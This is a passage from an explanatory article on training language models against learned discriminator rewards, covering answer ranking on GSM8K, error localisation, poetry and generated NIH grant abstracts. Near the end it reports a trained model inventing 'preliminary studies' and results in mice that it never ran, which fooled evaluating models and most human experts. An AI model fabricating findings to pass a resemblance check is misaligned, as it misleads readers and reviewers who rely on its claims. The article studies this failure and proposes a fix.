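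Fanconi and colleagues had their policies write 16 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest learned reward. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The biggest gain, 17 points, was for the policy that had fallen to 38 per cent on GSM8K, but it still ended 30 points below the best policy for the same model. A reward learned with one model also helped to rank another model's solutions in all 18 combinations tested, with gains of up to 13 points. Many of these combinations also involved a different data set.

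GAIL's discriminator would be a poor choice for ranking answers, since it becomes uninformative as the learner approaches the expert. R-AIRL's labels depend on whether answers agree, so its discriminator still has something to distinguish when the policy writes like the expert. Ranking also demands less of the reward than training a new agent from scratch, because the reward only has to sort solutions that a competent policy has already produced, and no policy is being optimized against it.

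Token-by-token rewards can also help find mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues took correct GSM8K solutions, planted one error in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best model, this drop came within seven tokens of the error 86 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent by chance. The planted errors were changed numbers and swapped operators, much like the corruptions in the training data, so the method may do worse on errors that models make on their own.

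### Writing that passes for an expert's

Nobody can score a poem with a program, so GPT-5 acted as the evaluator. It preferred the poems of Cai and colleagues' largest model to the expert's in 25 per cent of comparisons, against 6 per cent for a fine-tuned model. A discriminator could in principle learn to recognise what makes a poem good, because that is all on the page, whereas the truth of a text's claims about the world also depends on facts outside the text.

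Bou and colleagues' last experiment involved such texts. They trained a model with 32 billion weights to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title. The discriminator had 235 billion weights, and about 20,000 real abstracts served as references. Evaluators then saw a title with one real and one generated abstract and had to identify the generated one. The human evaluators all had or were working towards a doctorate in a biomedical field.

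They chose wrongly 55 per cent of the time, plus or minus nine points, which is consistent with guessing. For abstracts by three commercial models released in mid-2026, they were wrong 21 to 37 per cent of the time. But they had already been wrong 44 per cent of the time about abstracts the trained model wrote before this training, so the human results are only modest evidence that training helped. Five commercial models that took the same test provide stronger evidence. They were wrong about 35 per cent of the time for the trained model's abstracts, and at most 4 per cent of the time for those by the untrained model, the fine-tuned one and the commercial ones. Since 35 per cent is well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, the trained model's abstracts must still have differed detectably from real ones.

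This test measures resemblance, so it supports the visitation claim, that the policy does what the experts do, but nobody in the study assessed whether the proposed research was good.

One generated abstract proposes treating acute kidney injury with nanoparticles that carry several antioxidants. It claims that "our preliminary studies" showed the treatment worked in mice and outperformed bardoxolone methyl, which it calls the most advanced kidney-protecting drug in clinical development. The model had run no studies and was given only a title. All five evaluating models and most of the human experts identified this abstract as the real one. The real abstract describes particles made from tellurium and caffeic acid, and a different experiment in mice.

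Bou and colleagues list these "purported preliminary findings" among the ways the abstracts became more coherently argued during training. Real applicants cite preliminary findings, so an abstract without any is easier to recognise as generated, and the policy learns to include them. Better training would not fix this, because a policy that matched the references perfectly would still report preliminary findings as often as real applicants do, without having any.

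The guarantee that equal visits give equal returns covers only rewards that depend on what the discriminator receives, so it does not apply here. In multiplication, the discriminator receives the two numbers and the answer, which determine whether the product is correct. The title and abstract, however, don't include the laboratory records needed to check whether a result was obtained. A larger discriminator could use more of the text but still could not check the experiment. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the discriminator. An abstract that claimed a result missing from the data would then differ from the references, and the discriminator could learn to give it a low D.
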